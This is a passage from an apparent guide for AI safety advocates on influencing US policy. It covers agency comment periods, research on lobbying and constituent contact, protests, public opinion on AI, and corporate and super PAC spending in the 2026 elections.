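Levin (2025) explains that courts long treated an agency's duty to respond to significant comments as part of the test for whether a rule was reasonable, until the Supreme Court described it in 2015 as a separate procedural duty.

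A company can use this duty even when the agency rejects its advice. In 2021 the SEC proposed that companies disclose more about why they buy back their own shares. The US Chamber of Commerce, a business association, asked for weaker requirements, and the SEC largely refused. The Chamber sued, and in December 2023 a federal appeals court threw out the rule, partly because the SEC had not responded properly to the Chamber's comments.

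Agencies can skip the comment period under a few exceptions, such as having "good cause". Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program's *Notice and Comment in the Trump Administration* (2026) describes these exceptions as narrow, but the Union of Concerned Scientists (2025), an advocacy group, examined how six science agencies had issued final rules without a draft in the first months of President Trump's second term. A campaign that saves its best evidence for the comment period may therefore not get to submit it.

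Early research found little sign that businesses had more influence on rules than other commenters. Later work by Susan Webb Yackee and colleagues found that agencies respond to both the number and the content of comments, and that well-resourced commenters, particularly businesses, have disproportionate influence. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) summarises this research and adds the political scientist Daniel Carpenter's caution that a rule matching an industry's wishes doesn't by itself show that the industry captured the agency.

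Businesses also face little competition when they comment on proposed rules. Rossi and Stack point out in *Representative Rulemaking* (2023) that industry dominates most rulemakings, and that many receive no comments from citizens or public-interest groups. On an obscure AI rule, a small charity could be the only commenter arguing for stricter terms.

Steven Balla and colleagues found that mass comment campaigns had little measurable influence on final rules. Agencies don't decide by vote, and 10,000 identical letters contain only one argument, which officials can answer once. *Beyond Notice-and-Comment* (Holm and Goodwin, 2025) reports that individuals tend to send mass comments with little new information.

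Such campaigns may still work indirectly. *Chapter 5 Conclusion*, which concludes a longer study of pressure campaigns, reports that larger campaigns coincide with more involvement by members of Congress, and that coalitions with more of those members on their side are more likely to win. But prominent issues attract both letter-writers and politicians, so the letters may not be why the politicians got involved.

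Rachel Topazian and colleagues surveyed 115 former regulators from the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), who said they valued comments containing data and technical recommendations. The survey is better evidence of which comments regulators read carefully than of which ones change a rule, because people may remember their decisions as more evidence-based than they were. It also covers only one agency, which has a strong scientific tradition.

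Agencies are also more likely to grant some types of request than others. The Mercatus Center's *When Will They Listen?* examines rules with large economic effects and finds that agencies made changes on 42% of the issues that commenters raised. Requests to clarify wording succeeded more than half the time, much more often than requests for substantive changes. Agencies answered legal objections in the most detail but rarely changed the policy because of them.

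An agency's detailed answer to a comment is a poor sign that the comment had influence. Alexander Love analysed 854 federal rules issued between 2017 and 2023 and found that about two-thirds of agencies' citations to comments came with no change to the binding text. Agencies often cited comments they rejected, particularly those from well-resourced groups. Love argues that officials acknowledge comments to build a record they can defend in court while keeping control of the policy.

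A charity cited 30 times in a final rule would therefore overstate its influence if it reported 30 successes to its donors. On Love's average, about ten of those citations would come with a change, and the agency might have made some of those changes anyway. But counting only changes can understate a group's influence. If a group commented to defend a strong clause and the clause survived an industry attack, its comment may have helped.

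### Evidence in comments on AI

Tran and colleagues provide the most direct evidence on AI policy. They collected 13,698 comments from 40 federal dockets (the public files that agencies keep on a draft rule or a request for information) across ten agencies. After removing short comments, copies and unreadable files, they had 2,664 left. They used language models to extract the sources each comment cited, and checked the results against comments they had labelled by hand.

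Longer comments cite more sources, so the researchers compared commenters at equal length. The first column below applies their estimates to a comment of typical length. The other columns compare the number of sources of each kind with the number in a business comment.

| Commenter | Sources cited | Research articles | Legal sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business | 4.0 | 1 | 1 |
| Individual | 2.5 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
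| Trade association or coalition | 6.7 | 1.1* | 3.3 |
| Government body | 8.6 | 5.6 | 2.8* |
| Civil society group | 9.3 | 3.4 | 2.2 |
| University | 9.6 | 8.2 | 1.2* |

*The difference from business could be due to chance.

Businesses cited fewer sources than any other kind of organisation, and most of those were websites. Universities, government bodies and civil society groups all cited significantly more research. Tran and colleagues write in their abstract that all three also cited significantly more legal sources, but their detailed results support this only for civil society groups. Compared with businesses, trade associations cited the most law. These associations usually speak for companies, so firms may leave the legal argument to them, and counting firms alone makes industry look less prepared than it is.

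About 42% of the research citations were to preprints, papers not yet peer reviewed, and no type of commenter relied on them significantly more than business did. Advocates who cite new AI research before a journal has published it are therefore following common practice.

More than half of the commenters cited their own organisation's work. Just 38 of the 779 made 55% of these self-citations, and they included 13 civil society groups and ten businesses. An official who sees a charity cite itself on many dockets has reason to discount those citations, just as they would a company's.

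The study measures what commenters supply, so it can't show whether any of this evidence affected a decision. Many of the dockets have not led to a regulation, so they have no outcome to compare. The researchers also didn't examine how commenters used each source. They describe civil society groups as honest brokers because these groups cite many kinds of evidence, but a campaigner can also cite varied sources to support a single option.

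Counting citations also misses some of the most useful evidence. In its comment, a developer might report how many security incidents it had last year and what each cost to investigate, which is the kind of data the former EPA regulators valued. If the figures come from unpublished records, the comment may contain no citations.

### Can companies bury an agency in detail?

The legal scholar Wendy Wagner uses the term "information capture" for when well-resourced parties gain control over a rule by submitting so much technical material that others can't keep up. Agencies' duty to respond to significant comments encourages this, because an agency that overlooks a significant point risks losing in court, while a company faces no penalty for raising too many. Holm and Goodwin report that organised interests send massive comments apparently aimed at "packing the record" for later lawsuits.

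Suppose 50 companies each submit 200 pages on a draft rule. At 30 pages an hour, reading them all would take

$$\frac{50 \times 200}{30} \approx 333 \text{ hours},$$

or more than eight working weeks for one person. An agency could assign five people and finish in under two weeks. A charity with one analyst would have to ignore most of the material, and officials would hear no reply to the parts it didn't read. Language models make reading much cheaper, but they do the same for writing.

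Tran and colleagues found little support for the idea that public comments alone let AI companies capture regulators in this way. Their results count against one version, in which companies' comments are unusually dense with research that nobody else can match. They are a weaker test of Wagner's version, which depends on volume, because comparing comments at equal length removes most of the effect of volume. The researchers also left out appendices, although only 165 submissions had more than one attachment. Companies could still have an information advantage in private meetings, or because only they know how their models behave in use.

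For now, the information companies omit from their comments is probably a bigger problem for an AI safety group than the information they include. The group can ask the agency to request specific figures from developers. If the agency publishes the answers, other commenters can use them too.

### Asking lawmakers to challenge or defend a rule

A group that can't persuade an agency directly can turn to the members of Congress who oversee it. Those members can question officials at hearings, write critical letters or threaten to cut the agency's budget. This takes staff time, so the subsidy model should apply to oversight as it does to bills.

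Hall and Miler, in *What Happens After the Alarm?*, tested this on the EPA's 1996 proposal for stricter limits on smog and soot. They interviewed 15 lobbyists and counted the arguments that the 51 members of the House Commerce Committee made in hearings and in letters to the agency. To identify allies, they used health and environmental groups' private ratings of each member's likely support, which were made more than a month before lobbying began and so could not have been affected by it.

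Both sides lobbied mainly their allies, and allies who had more contact with lobbyists made more arguments. A typical supporter of the limits would make about one argument with no contact from the health and environmental groups, and almost four after 30 contacts. For industry's allies, 30 contacts were associated with a rise from 2.5 arguments to about four. Lobbyists described drafting questions for hearings and taking "panic calls" from staff who needed questions. Industry's campaign donations had no detectable effect.

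These results are encouraging for groups that can't donate, but industry lobbyists made about twice as many contacts. Lobbyists may also have spent more time with members they already expected to be active. Hall and Miler tested for this and found no sign of it, though a test on 51 people can easily miss a moderate bias. The results also don't show that the members' arguments changed the rule. President Clinton approved the new limits in June 1997 despite industry's larger effort.

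Kinnard studied 451 comments that members of Congress sent on rules the SEC proposed between 2010 and 2022. The SEC cited longer comments more often, but it didn't cite committee chairs or members of the majority party more often than others. The median comment was only two pages long, so a group could help an ordinary member stand out by supplying the evidence for a more detailed comment. Love's results apply here too, since the SEC may cite a comment only to politely reject it.

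### Writing a comment an agency can use

The EPA advises commenters to identify the section they are discussing, explain their reasons, suggest alternative wording, and provide data and the assumptions behind it. A charity should also ask for clarification wherever the draft is ambiguous, since those requests succeed most often. It should raise any legal objection even if the agency is unlikely to accept it, because courts often refuse to consider a point that nobody made during the comment period.

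Suppose a draft rule requires developers to report a "serious incident", which section 4(b) defines as one that causes a death or at least $10 million in damage. A comment that calls AI an urgent threat and asks for a stronger rule gives officials nothing to put in the text. A useful one might read as follows, with invented figures:

> Section 4(b) would miss an AI agent that breaks into another company's network and copies private files, if the damage is small or hard to price. We suggest adding "or access by a model to a computer system without the owner's permission". Twelve developers told us they had nine such incidents in total last year, and the draft would cover none of them. If each report takes six hours, the change would add an average of 4.5 hours of work a year for each of these developers. We also ask the agency to clarify whether the reporting deadline runs from the incident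 or from its discovery.

The group should attach its survey questions and explain how it chose the 12 developers. If they all volunteered, they may be more careful than the rest of the industry, and the true number of incidents could be higher.

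## Mobilising constituents and the public

Form letters have little effect on agency officials, who don't face elections. Legislators do, so messages from voters may matter more to them. Political scientists call pressure through voters, the media or protest "outside lobbying", and direct contact with officials, such as a private meeting, "inside lobbying".

### Showing that people care, and making more of them care

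*Outside Lobbying* (Kollman, 1998), which draws on interviews with more than 90 group leaders and policymakers, argues that officials can learn from groups' public appeals how much people care about a policy, known as its salience. Researchers had previously thought that groups made these appeals mainly for internal reasons, such as recruiting members. According to McKissick's review of the book, officials usually have a fair idea of a policy's popularity but are less sure of its salience. A legislator may know that 70% of voters want safety tests for AI, but not whether any of them will remember the subject at the next election.

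Letters to a legislator can be a costly signal that people care about an issue, as long as they cost more to get from people who don't. Suppose a group pays $1 to contact each supporter. If supporters care, one in ten writes, so 500 letters cost $5,000. If they don't, only one in 100 writes, and 500 letters cost $50,000. If passing a law is worth $20,000 to the group, it would pay only in the first case, so a legislator who gets 500 letters can conclude that people care. But if software cuts the cost of each contact to ten cents, the group would pay in both cases, and the legislator can no longer tell from the letters whether people care.

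Outside lobbying can also interest people in an issue they hadn't cared about. The political scientist E. E. Schattschneider argued in 1960 that the losing side in a private dispute has the most to gain from drawing in bystanders. For example, two anti-piracy bills that film and music companies strongly supported had been doing well in Congress while few voters were watching. In January 2012, Wikipedia and other websites shut down for a day in protest, millions of people signed petitions or looked up their representatives, and congressional leaders shelved both bills within days.

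Mobilising existing supporters makes most sense when a policy is popular and officials underestimate how much people care. Kollman's dissertation, *Outside lobbying*, compared more than 60 groups' positions with opinion polls and found that groups in line with public opinion used outside lobbying more. Bringing more people into the dispute suits a group that is losing in private and expects most of them to take its side. A group whose technical amendment is quietly making progress should probably avoid publicity, because a news story might alert a company that would oppose it.

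In a 2019 study of lobbying on EU legislation, Iskander De Bruycker and Jan Beyers also found that the success of outside lobbying depended on public support for a group's position. This may help explain Mahoney's finding that lobbyists who mobilised mass support tended to fail, since some of them were probably promoting unpopular policies.

### Experiments with calls and emails

Daniel Bergan, a communication researcher, ran the first experiment on constituents' messages in New Hampshire, with a campaign for smoke-free workplaces. In Bridge Michigan's *Want tougher gun laws?*, he describes randomly choosing which legislators the campaign would ask constituents to email. *Writing Your Representatives*, an advocate's review of the evidence, reports that legislators received an average of about three emails each and that the campaign raised support by 20 percentage points.

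This is a surprisingly large effect for three emails, and the experiment was small. *Experiments in Advocacy* (Magee 2020) puts the number of legislators at 120. If the campaign targeted half of them, and about half would have voted yes anyway, a simple comparison would have a margin of error of about 18 points, so the true effect could be anywhere from 2 to 38 points. A careful design can narrow that range, but small studies that find a statistically significant effect tend to exaggerate it.

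Bergan concluded the study by suggesting that phone calls might work better than emails (conclusion reprinted in Better Democracy NZ, *Does Grassroots Lobbying Work?*, 2009). Bergan and Rick Cole tested calls in Michigan in 2011, when a coalition wanted a law requiring schools to have anti-bullying policies. A consulting firm phoned constituents, read them a short description of the bill and asked if they would tell their legislator to support it. The firm then put those who agreed through to the legislator's office.

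*Constituent contacts can influence how legislators vote* (Bergan, 2015) reports an experiment that randomly assigned Michigan's 148 state legislators to receive either no calls from constituents about a bill or a target of 22, 33 or 65. Those in the groups that received calls were 11 to 12 percentage points more likely to vote for the bill. Sixty-five calls worked no better than 22, perhaps because state legislators hear so little from voters on most issues that a few calls are enough to get their attention. A campaign that targeted 20 undecided legislators would gain two or three votes if the effect were the same.

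A third experiment suggests that it matters who calls a legislator. According to Camp and colleagues' summary, Yan found in 2020 that calls from an interest group's staff did not make state legislators more likely to support the group's bill, but there was some evidence that calls from constituents did. A small AI group might therefore do better to help residents of a district call their legislator than to make the calls itself.

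### Would the same tactics work in Congress?

Bergan warns that the effect would probably be smaller on a well-publicised issue that divides the parties. The bullying bill got little media attention, and the parties had no clear positions on it.

Congressional offices also get far more messages. New Hampshire has about one state representative for every 3,500 people, so three emails there are equivalent to about 650 in a US House district of 760,000. *Writing Your Representatives* reports that members of Congress were already receiving 1,000 to 1,500 messages a week in 2013. A campaign that sent each member three emails would have little chance of being noticed.

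The same review estimates the cost of a campaign. Its model multiplies the votes gained per message by the chance that those votes change the result, and puts a value on volunteers' time. Changing one result would take about 17,000 messages and $440,000 in Michigan, or 2.2 million messages and $58 million in Congress. The estimate for Congress ranges from $4 million to $500 million, and no experiment has tested messages to Congress in this way, so it is little more than an informed guess. The comparison still gives small groups a reason to start with state legislatures.

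Sending legislators more messages can backfire. *How the Flattened Costs of Grassroots Lobbying Affect Legislator Responsiveness* surveyed state legislators and found that a higher number of messages had no effect on their responsiveness on prominent issues and reduced it on obscure ones. The study argues that email is now so easy to send that volume is a poor guide to public concern, so legislators judge messages by whether they trust them. Language models will probably strengthen this effect by making convincing letters easier to produce. The survey is consistent with Bergan's experiments, because a few calls from identifiable constituents are very different from a large number of near-identical emails.

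Mobilising the public can backfire. In March 2024 the video app TikTok urged its American users to call Congress about a bill that would force its Chinese owner to sell it. Calls flooded House offices, and the committee considering the bill approved it 50–0 the same day. The committee might have approved it anyway, but some members said the calls confirmed their fears about the app's power over its users. AI developers could also mobilise their millions of users against a law, and they would face the same risk.

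In a 2011 Congressional Management Foundation survey, congressional staff said that constituents' visits influenced them more than individual messages did, and individual messages more than form letters. Staff had reason to flatter constituents, so their ranking of these methods is more informative than their claim that constituents matter. Giving clear reasons also helps an office count a message correctly. During the fight over repealing the Affordable Care Act, President Obama's health insurance law, one chief of staff's office sorted messages into three groups: those from people who wanted to keep the law, those from people who thought the repeal bill didn't go far enough, and those from people who supported the bill. A message that said only "vote no" could have belonged to either of the first two groups. Someone writing about an AI bill can avoid this ambiguity by naming the bill and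 saying whether it is too strict or too weak.

### Giving lawmakers poll results

The people who contact politicians are not representative of the public. In 2018, 23% of Americans said they had done so in the past year, according to figures cited by the economist Lucy Page. David Broockman and Christopher Skovron found that state politicians in both parties overestimated how conservative their constituents were, perhaps partly because Republicans contacted them more.

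A poll can correct legislators' mistakes about what their constituents want. In *Can Learning Constituency Opinion Affect How Legislators Vote?*, Butler and Nickerson (2011) surveyed more than 10,000 people in New Mexico about the governor's spending proposals before a special legislative session in 2008. They gave randomly chosen legislators the results for their own districts. Those legislators were much more likely to vote in line with local opinion than those who didn't get the results.

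Legislators have to look at the results first, though. Joshua Kalla and Ethan Porter later invited 2,346 state legislators to use an online summary of their constituents' views. Only 11% opened it, and those who did were no better at judging local opinion afterwards. New Mexico's legislators probably paid attention because their figures were about a decision they were about to make.

European evidence is less encouraging. Flöthe (2019), in *Speaking for the People?*, examined 380 groups and other advocates working on 50 issues in five countries. Those who supplied expert information were more likely to succeed, while supplying information about public preferences did not help and may have hurt. Flöthe suggests that weaker groups may use public opinion to make up for a lack of expertise, and that policymakers can often learn what the public wants in other ways. A poll of one senator's state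 on a bill due for a vote next week is therefore probably more useful than a national poll showing that people want AI regulation, because polls that specific are much rarer.

A poll can also work against the group that pays for it. In New Mexico, legislators who learned that their voters disliked a proposal had a reason to oppose it.

### Messages that frighten people can stop them acting

Before constituents can influence a legislator, someone has to persuade them to call. Magee describes an experiment in which the political scientist Hahrie Han emailed members of a health care group to ask them to sign a pledge. Of those who received a standard email, 3.7% signed. The share rose to 8.9% when the email mentioned their past contact with the group, and to 11% when it quoted their own earlier words.

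A study of about 100,000 people by Adam Seth Levine and Reuben Kline is more worrying for advocates on AI risk. Some people received a standard email about climate change, and others the same email with an added paragraph about how climate change would threaten their health or food supply. The added paragraphs made people more supportive of action on climate change but less willing to act themselves. Petition signatures fell by 13% with the health threat and by 15% with the food threat. In a later study, a message about the harms of pollution also reduced signatures, while one about the health benefits of clean energy increased them.

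Nobody knows whether warnings about human extinction have the same effect, but a campaign could find out by sending two versions of its next email, one describing the danger and the other describing what the proposed law would make safer. It should count the calls readers make as well as asking how worried they are.

### Which protests impress politicians

For a 2017 article, Ruud Wouters and Stefaan Walgrave showed Belgian politicians television news reports about a demonstration, varying the protesters' respectability, unity, numbers and commitment. Numbers and unity had the strongest effects on how important politicians thought the issue was, what position they took and what they said they would do. The effects did not depend on politicians' existing views, although those views mattered more than any of these four features.

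The study measured politicians' stated intentions after a single news report. Andreas Madestam and three co-authors examined what politicians do, using the weather on 15 April 2009, when the conservative Tea Party movement held rallies across the United States. Rain kept people at home in some places but not in others, so rally sizes varied almost at random. Places with dry weather, and so bigger rallies, cast more Republican votes in 2010, and their representatives voted more conservatively. The rallies seem to have worked partly by recruiting local activists who stayed active afterwards.

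By this standard, protests about AI risk are weak. In June 2025 PauseAI, a protest group, gathered a few dozen people outside Google DeepMind's London office to accuse the company of breaking a promise on safety reporting. In August the group published a letter making the same accusation, signed by 60 British parliamentarians. The signatures are a better result than the turnout, but they probably came more from direct contact with politicians than from the protest. Unity is also a problem, since some protesters want a temporary pause, some want a permanent ban and others mainly object to job losses or data centres. An organiser could ask everyone at a protest to make the same demand that day, even if they disagree about what should follow.

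### Do radical groups help moderate ones?

A radical group might make moderate groups look reasonable by comparison, or it might discredit the whole cause. Researchers call either result a radical flank effect.

In 2022, Brent Simpson, Robb Willer and Matthew Feinberg tested whether a radical group affects support for a moderate group in the same movement. In two online experiments, 2,772 people read about a moderate animal rights or climate group, and some also read about a more radical one. A radical group that used tactics such as property damage increased support for the moderate group, but one that merely had more extreme aims did not. The moderate group seemed less radical by contrast, although its description hadn't changed.

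Evidence from Britain is similar. In November 2022 Just Stop Oil, a climate group, disrupted London's orbital motorway for several days. Markus Ostarek and colleagues surveyed about 1,400 people before and after the protests, and found that support for the more moderate Friends of the Earth rose from about 50% to 53%. People who had become more aware of Just Stop Oil were more likely to identify with Friends of the Earth. Support for climate policies didn't change, and the study had no comparison group of people who hadn't heard about the protests.

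Feinberg, Willer and Chloe Kovacheff, however, reported six experiments in 2020 in which tactics such as blocking roads and vandalism reduced support for the movements that used them. Omar Wasow's study of the 1960s civil rights era found that peaceful protests drew sympathetic attention, especially when police attacked the protesters, while violent protests pushed some white voters towards the Republicans in the 1968 election.

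These findings can all be true, because a moderate organisation may gain supporters while the movement as a whole becomes less popular. For AI, the harm looks more likely than the benefit. Moderate groups benefit from the contrast with radical ones only if people can tell them apart, and few voters could name even one AI safety organisation. In November 2025 OpenAI told its San Francisco staff to stay indoors after a reported threat from someone previously associated with Stop AI, a group whose members had blocked the company's doors. Stop AI said it was committed to nonviolence, but a legislator who reads the story may not distinguish Stop AI from a charity that drafts amendments. Moderate groups should condemn threats immediately, above all for moral reasons, and make their own demands easy to recognise.

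### What Americans think about AI

Polls show broad support for regulating AI and growing unease about the technology.

| Poll of Americans | Finding |
|---|---|
| Gallup, spring 2025 | 80% would keep safety and data-security rules even if AI developed more slowly |
| YouGov, June 2025 | 47% expected AI to harm society, up from 34% in December 2024 |
| NBC News, March 2026 | 57% of voters thought AI's risks outweighed its benefits, and 34% thought the opposite |
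| Quinnipiac, March 2026 | About three-quarters thought the government was doing too little to regulate AI |

Gallup's result is the most useful because its question included a drawback. But people who have thought little about an issue can change their answers when they hear opposing arguments, and none of these questions included the risk of losing a race with China.

In Kollman's terms, AI regulation is popular but not yet very salient. When Gallup asks Americans to name the country's most important problem, only about 1% mention AI, far fewer than mention subjects such as the economy and immigration. A legislator who ignores AI regulation therefore probably has little to fear from voters. Advocates have a good reason to show that some voters do care, but they will struggle to find many who do.

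Most people who worry about AI put other concerns ahead of human extinction. In an August 2024 Pew Research Center survey, 66% of Americans were highly concerned about AI spreading inaccurate information, 57% about a loss of human connection and 56% about jobs. In a June 2025 YouGov poll, 43% were concerned that AI might end the human race. The gap in high concern is wider, because YouGov's figure includes people who were only "somewhat" concerned.

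Seismic, which studies public attitudes to AI, has suggested that advocates start with concerns people already have, such as jobs or mental health, and raise catastrophic risk later. This could recruit many more callers, but they, like the child-safety groups, may be satisfied by a narrower law. The group should therefore tell them early which bill it will ask them to support.

Letter-writing campaigns on AI risk have not yet made much use of the experimental evidence. *Writing Your Representatives* found no mailing list devoted to such campaigns. ControlAI and the promoters of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* offered online forms for writing to legislators, but the letters expressed general concern about the risk without mentioning a bill. Such letters may help put AI on the agenda. But Bergan's experiments tested messages about a particular bill that was about to get a vote,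 so they give little reason to expect general letters to change votes. A group with a few hundred willing supporters might do better to record their districts and contact them when a bill reaches a committee.

### Could AI become a party issue?

Most federal laws need votes from both parties to get through the Senate, so a campaign that makes AI safety popular with Democrats but unpopular with Republicans could make a law less likely. Opinion on climate change split along party lines in this way. In 1998, a little under half of Republicans and a similar share of Democrats told Gallup that global warming had already begun to have effects. By 2008, the figure was about three-quarters among Democrats and about four in ten among Republicans. The political scientist Gabriel Lenz has found that voters often choose a politician first and then adopt that politician's policy views, so a split between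 party leaders can spread quickly to voters.

Voters had not divided over AI in this way by 2025. Pew found that 50% of Republicans and 51% of Democrats were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life. In Gallup's poll, 88% of Democrats and 79% of Republicans wanted to keep safety rules even if the rules slowed development. More Republicans (54%) than Democrats (36%) trusted the United States to regulate AI well, but that gap may mostly reflect who was president and could reverse after an election. All these figures predate the Hugging Face break-in and the 2026 election campaign, so they may be out of date.

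Politicians disagree about AI regulation within the Republican Party as well as between the parties. In 2025 Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, proposed compulsory testing of advanced AI systems while the Trump administration was trying to block state AI rules. The split among Republicans makes it easier for a Republican legislator to support regulation without seeming disloyal. But if the president made opposition to AI rules a test of loyalty, many Republican voters might follow him, and earlier polls would be a poor guide to their views.

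Advocates can reduce the risk by choosing their messengers carefully. Magee describes an experiment by Adam Berinsky on a false rumour that the Affordable Care Act would create "death panels" to decide who got treatment. Support for the law was 51% among people who hadn't read the rumour and 42% among those who had. When a prominent Republican corrected the rumour, support recovered to 48%, but when a Democrat did so, it fell to 37%. Republicans had opposed the law, so a Republican had no obvious motive to defend it. By the same logic, a conservative governor or a retired general would probably be a more convincing messenger than a Democratic senator against the claim that safety tests would hand China the lead in AI.

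## Facing opponents with more money

Companies that oppose an AI law can fund lobbyists, candidates and their own appeals to voters. Baumgartner's team found only a weak link between resources and policy change in Washington, but companies also spend money in ways that researchers find hard to trace.

### How companies turn money into political power

In *The Political Power of Firms*, Bombardini and Trebbi (2025) study what gives a company bargaining power with members of Congress. They put a dollar value on campaign contributions, lobbying, politically useful charity, connections with government and employees' votes. For 716 large US companies in 2015 and 2016, the total averaged about $7 million a year, or 0.05% of revenue. That is tiny compared with what such companies spend on marketing or research, but not far below the median chief executive's pay of $9.9 million.

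| Channel | Example | How well researchers can measure it |
|---|---|---|
| Campaign money | Donations from executives | Well, from federal filings, unless the money passes through a group that hides its donors |
| Lobbying | Lobbyists' salaries and fees | Partly, because reports give totals but don't name the officials contacted |
| Charity | A grant in a committee member's district | Partly, because company foundations list their grants but companies needn't list direct gifts |
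| Hiring | Recruiting a former regulator | Partly, from executives' published careers |
| Employees' votes | Asking staff to write to Congress | Roughly, from the size of the workforce |
| Public advocacy | Advertisements about a policy | Badly, because companies don't have to report it |
| Investment | Plans for a new data centre | Badly, because officials may give way before anyone makes a threat |

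Even the official lobbying figures are probably too low. A former senator who advises companies on policy doesn't have to register as a lobbyist if lobbying takes up less than 20% of their time.

Officials who don't know that a company has donated to a non-profit might mistake the non-profit's comments for independent support. In research that Bombardini and Trebbi review, a grant from a company's foundation made a non-profit 76% more likely to comment on the same draft rule as the company, and the two comments tended to use similar language.

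Employees' votes were the most valuable channel for most of the companies, at an estimated $145.60 per US worker. At that rate, employees' votes would be worth about $146 million to a retailer with a million US workers, but only about $0.7 million to an AI developer with 5,000. AI developers therefore have more reason to rely on other channels.

One of those is "dark money", which Bombardini and Trebbi left out because they couldn't trace it. US "social welfare" organisations don't have to name their donors publicly, and they can spend up to about half their money on politics. But one such group can spend half of a donation on politics and pass the rest to a second group, which does the same. If the chain is long enough, the political share approaches the whole donation:

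$$\frac{1}{2}+\frac{1}{4}+\frac{1}{8}+\dots = 1.$$

Money can also influence policy without being spent. Suppose a legislator thinks there is a 20% chance that an industry group will attack anyone who supports an AI bill, and that its advertisements would cut the legislator's chance of re-election by ten percentage points. Supporting the bill then lowers that chance by two points on average. If the legislator cares only about re-election and the bill would gain them less than two points, they will drop it. A researcher who compares spending with votes would miss the group's influence, because the group spent nothing.

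The political scientist Charles Lindblom argued in *Politics and Markets* (1977) that governments' dependence on investment gives business a privileged position, because voters blame the government when companies stop building and hiring. Bombardini and Trebbi don't measure this dependence. *These are the candidates attracting the most AI money in the midterms* (Rouhandeh, 2026) describes the Trump administration as having bet its economic platform on AI. The threat to invest elsewhere works better against some rules than others. A developer could build a data centre in Texas to avoid a rule in Ohio, but it couldn't escape a California law covering every model on sale in the state by moving its headquarters.

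### When business loses

Companies have the most influence over policy when few voters are paying attention. In *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011), the political scientist Pepper Culpepper compared disputes over company takeovers and executive pay in several rich countries. Managers usually got their way on technical questions that voters ignored, partly because politicians deferred to their expertise. They lost much of that advantage once voters started to care.

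A united business community can still lose. Mark Smith's *American Business and Political Power* (2000) used the US Chamber of Commerce's positions to find issues on which American business was united. The public tended to notice these issues too, so the outcomes depended heavily on public opinion and elections. A divided industry helps reformers because they can point to a company that accepts the rule. When DuPont endorsed limits on CFCs, it became harder for other producers to argue that limits were unworkable.

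A clear public majority also helps, but it may not last. In 2012 Michigan voted on whether to require utilities to generate at least 25% of their electricity from renewable sources by 2025. Most voters polled two months earlier were in favour. After an opposition campaign that two utilities largely paid for, the proposal lost by 62% to 38%. Ballot proposals often lose support as the vote approaches, so the campaign may not explain the whole drop.

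*The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026) reports that in November 2026 voters went against the industry in 40 of 41 local measures on data centres across ten states. Residents can easily picture a large building near their homes that uses a lot of electricity. Safety tests for frontier models are also popular but much harder to picture, so advocates can't assume the same voters would defend them against a well-funded campaign.

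### Two AI networks in the 2026 primaries

In August 2025, opponents of strict AI rules launched Leading the Future, a network of super PACs. These are US political committees that can raise and spend unlimited money on elections but can't donate to candidates. Leading the Future's biggest donors include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz. According to Citation Needed, a newsletter that tracks the technology industry's political spending, the network copied the cryptocurrency industry's Fairshake network, with separate committees to back candidates in each party.

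A rival network, Public First, started a few months later to support stronger safeguards. Its donors include Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who gave $1 million.

*AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) found that the two networks spent $50.7 million in the primaries. They spent $21.3 million of this supporting or opposing Alex Bores, a state legislator running for the Democratic nomination in New York's 12th congressional district. Bores had co-written the RAISE Act, New York's AI safety law.

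Bores lost in June, although most of the AI money supported him. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) puts the spending at about $15 million for Bores and more than $8.1 million against him, a slightly higher total than Sledge's. The winner, Micah Lasher, also campaigned on AI safety, so Leading the Future kept a prominent critic out of Congress without gaining an obvious ally. Other state legislators might conclude that writing an AI bill will attract well-funded opposition, or that it will attract even better-funded support.

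By late October, only 5% of the networks' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. Observers whom Sledge interviewed for The Intercept's *How AIPAC and AI Spent Their Money This Midterm Election* (2026) thought the networks had realised how unpopular AI had become. Sledge also suggests that the networks may have backed candidates in safe seats because a few friendly members of Congress can sometimes stop a law. That would be a sensible strategy for a group defending the status quo.

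### What happened in November

Democrats won control of Congress. Leading the Future spent $4.8 million supporting Darline Graham, a Republican running for the Senate in South Carolina, more than it spent on any other competitive race. Annie Andrews, who had nicknamed Graham "Data Center Darline", defeated her.

The table uses Gage's account of the results. Tomorrow Together and Guardrails Alliance are smaller groups that mainly attacked candidates they saw as too close to the AI industry.

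| Group | What it wants | General-election results |
|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | One light federal law that overrides state rules | Lost three competitive races; won mostly in safe seats |
| Public First | Binding safety rules for frontier developers | Its Democrats won; its Republicans mostly lost |
| Tomorrow Together and Guardrails Alliance | To make AI money a political liability | All ten candidates they attacked lost |

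The industry's critics outspent its supporters in these races. Gage counts $44.4 million in spending by groups that wanted stronger rules and $27.9 million by Leading the Future and its allies. But Leading the Future had more than $20 million left afterwards, and these figures leave out what companies spend on lobbying.

Public First called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts". Leading the Future said it was committed to a "multi-cycle effort" and pointed to 2028. OpenAI's Sam Altman had said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

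*Was this the AI election?* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that before the vote, industry-backed groups accused safety groups of preparing to take credit for victories that had other causes. The accusation has some merit, because Democrats gained more than 40 House seats. The Democrats Public First backed won and the Republicans it backed mostly lost, which is roughly what would have happened if its money had made no difference.

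Polls don't settle how much AI mattered either. In an exit poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote. But in another poll, which let people name any issue as the most important, fewer than 0.5% named AI or data centres. Many people will agree that something matters when a pollster mentions it, even if they wouldn't have thought of it themselves. *US Midterms Favor Candidates Backing AI Regulation* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026), written for the Center for AI Safety, also calls AI's effect on the congressional results unclear, even though the center supports regulation.

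### Why a win rate says little about the money

Fairshake, the cryptocurrency network, claimed to have backed the winner in about 92% of its races in 2026. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) separated the safe races from the close ones and found that Fairshake won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favourite, but only ten of the 18 competitive ones. About half of its $154.5 million went to the losing side.

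A high win rate is easy to produce. Suppose a network backs 20 candidates who each have a 98% chance of winning and five who each have a 50% chance, and its money changes nothing. It can still expect

$$20 \times 0.98 + 5 \times 0.5 = 22.1$$

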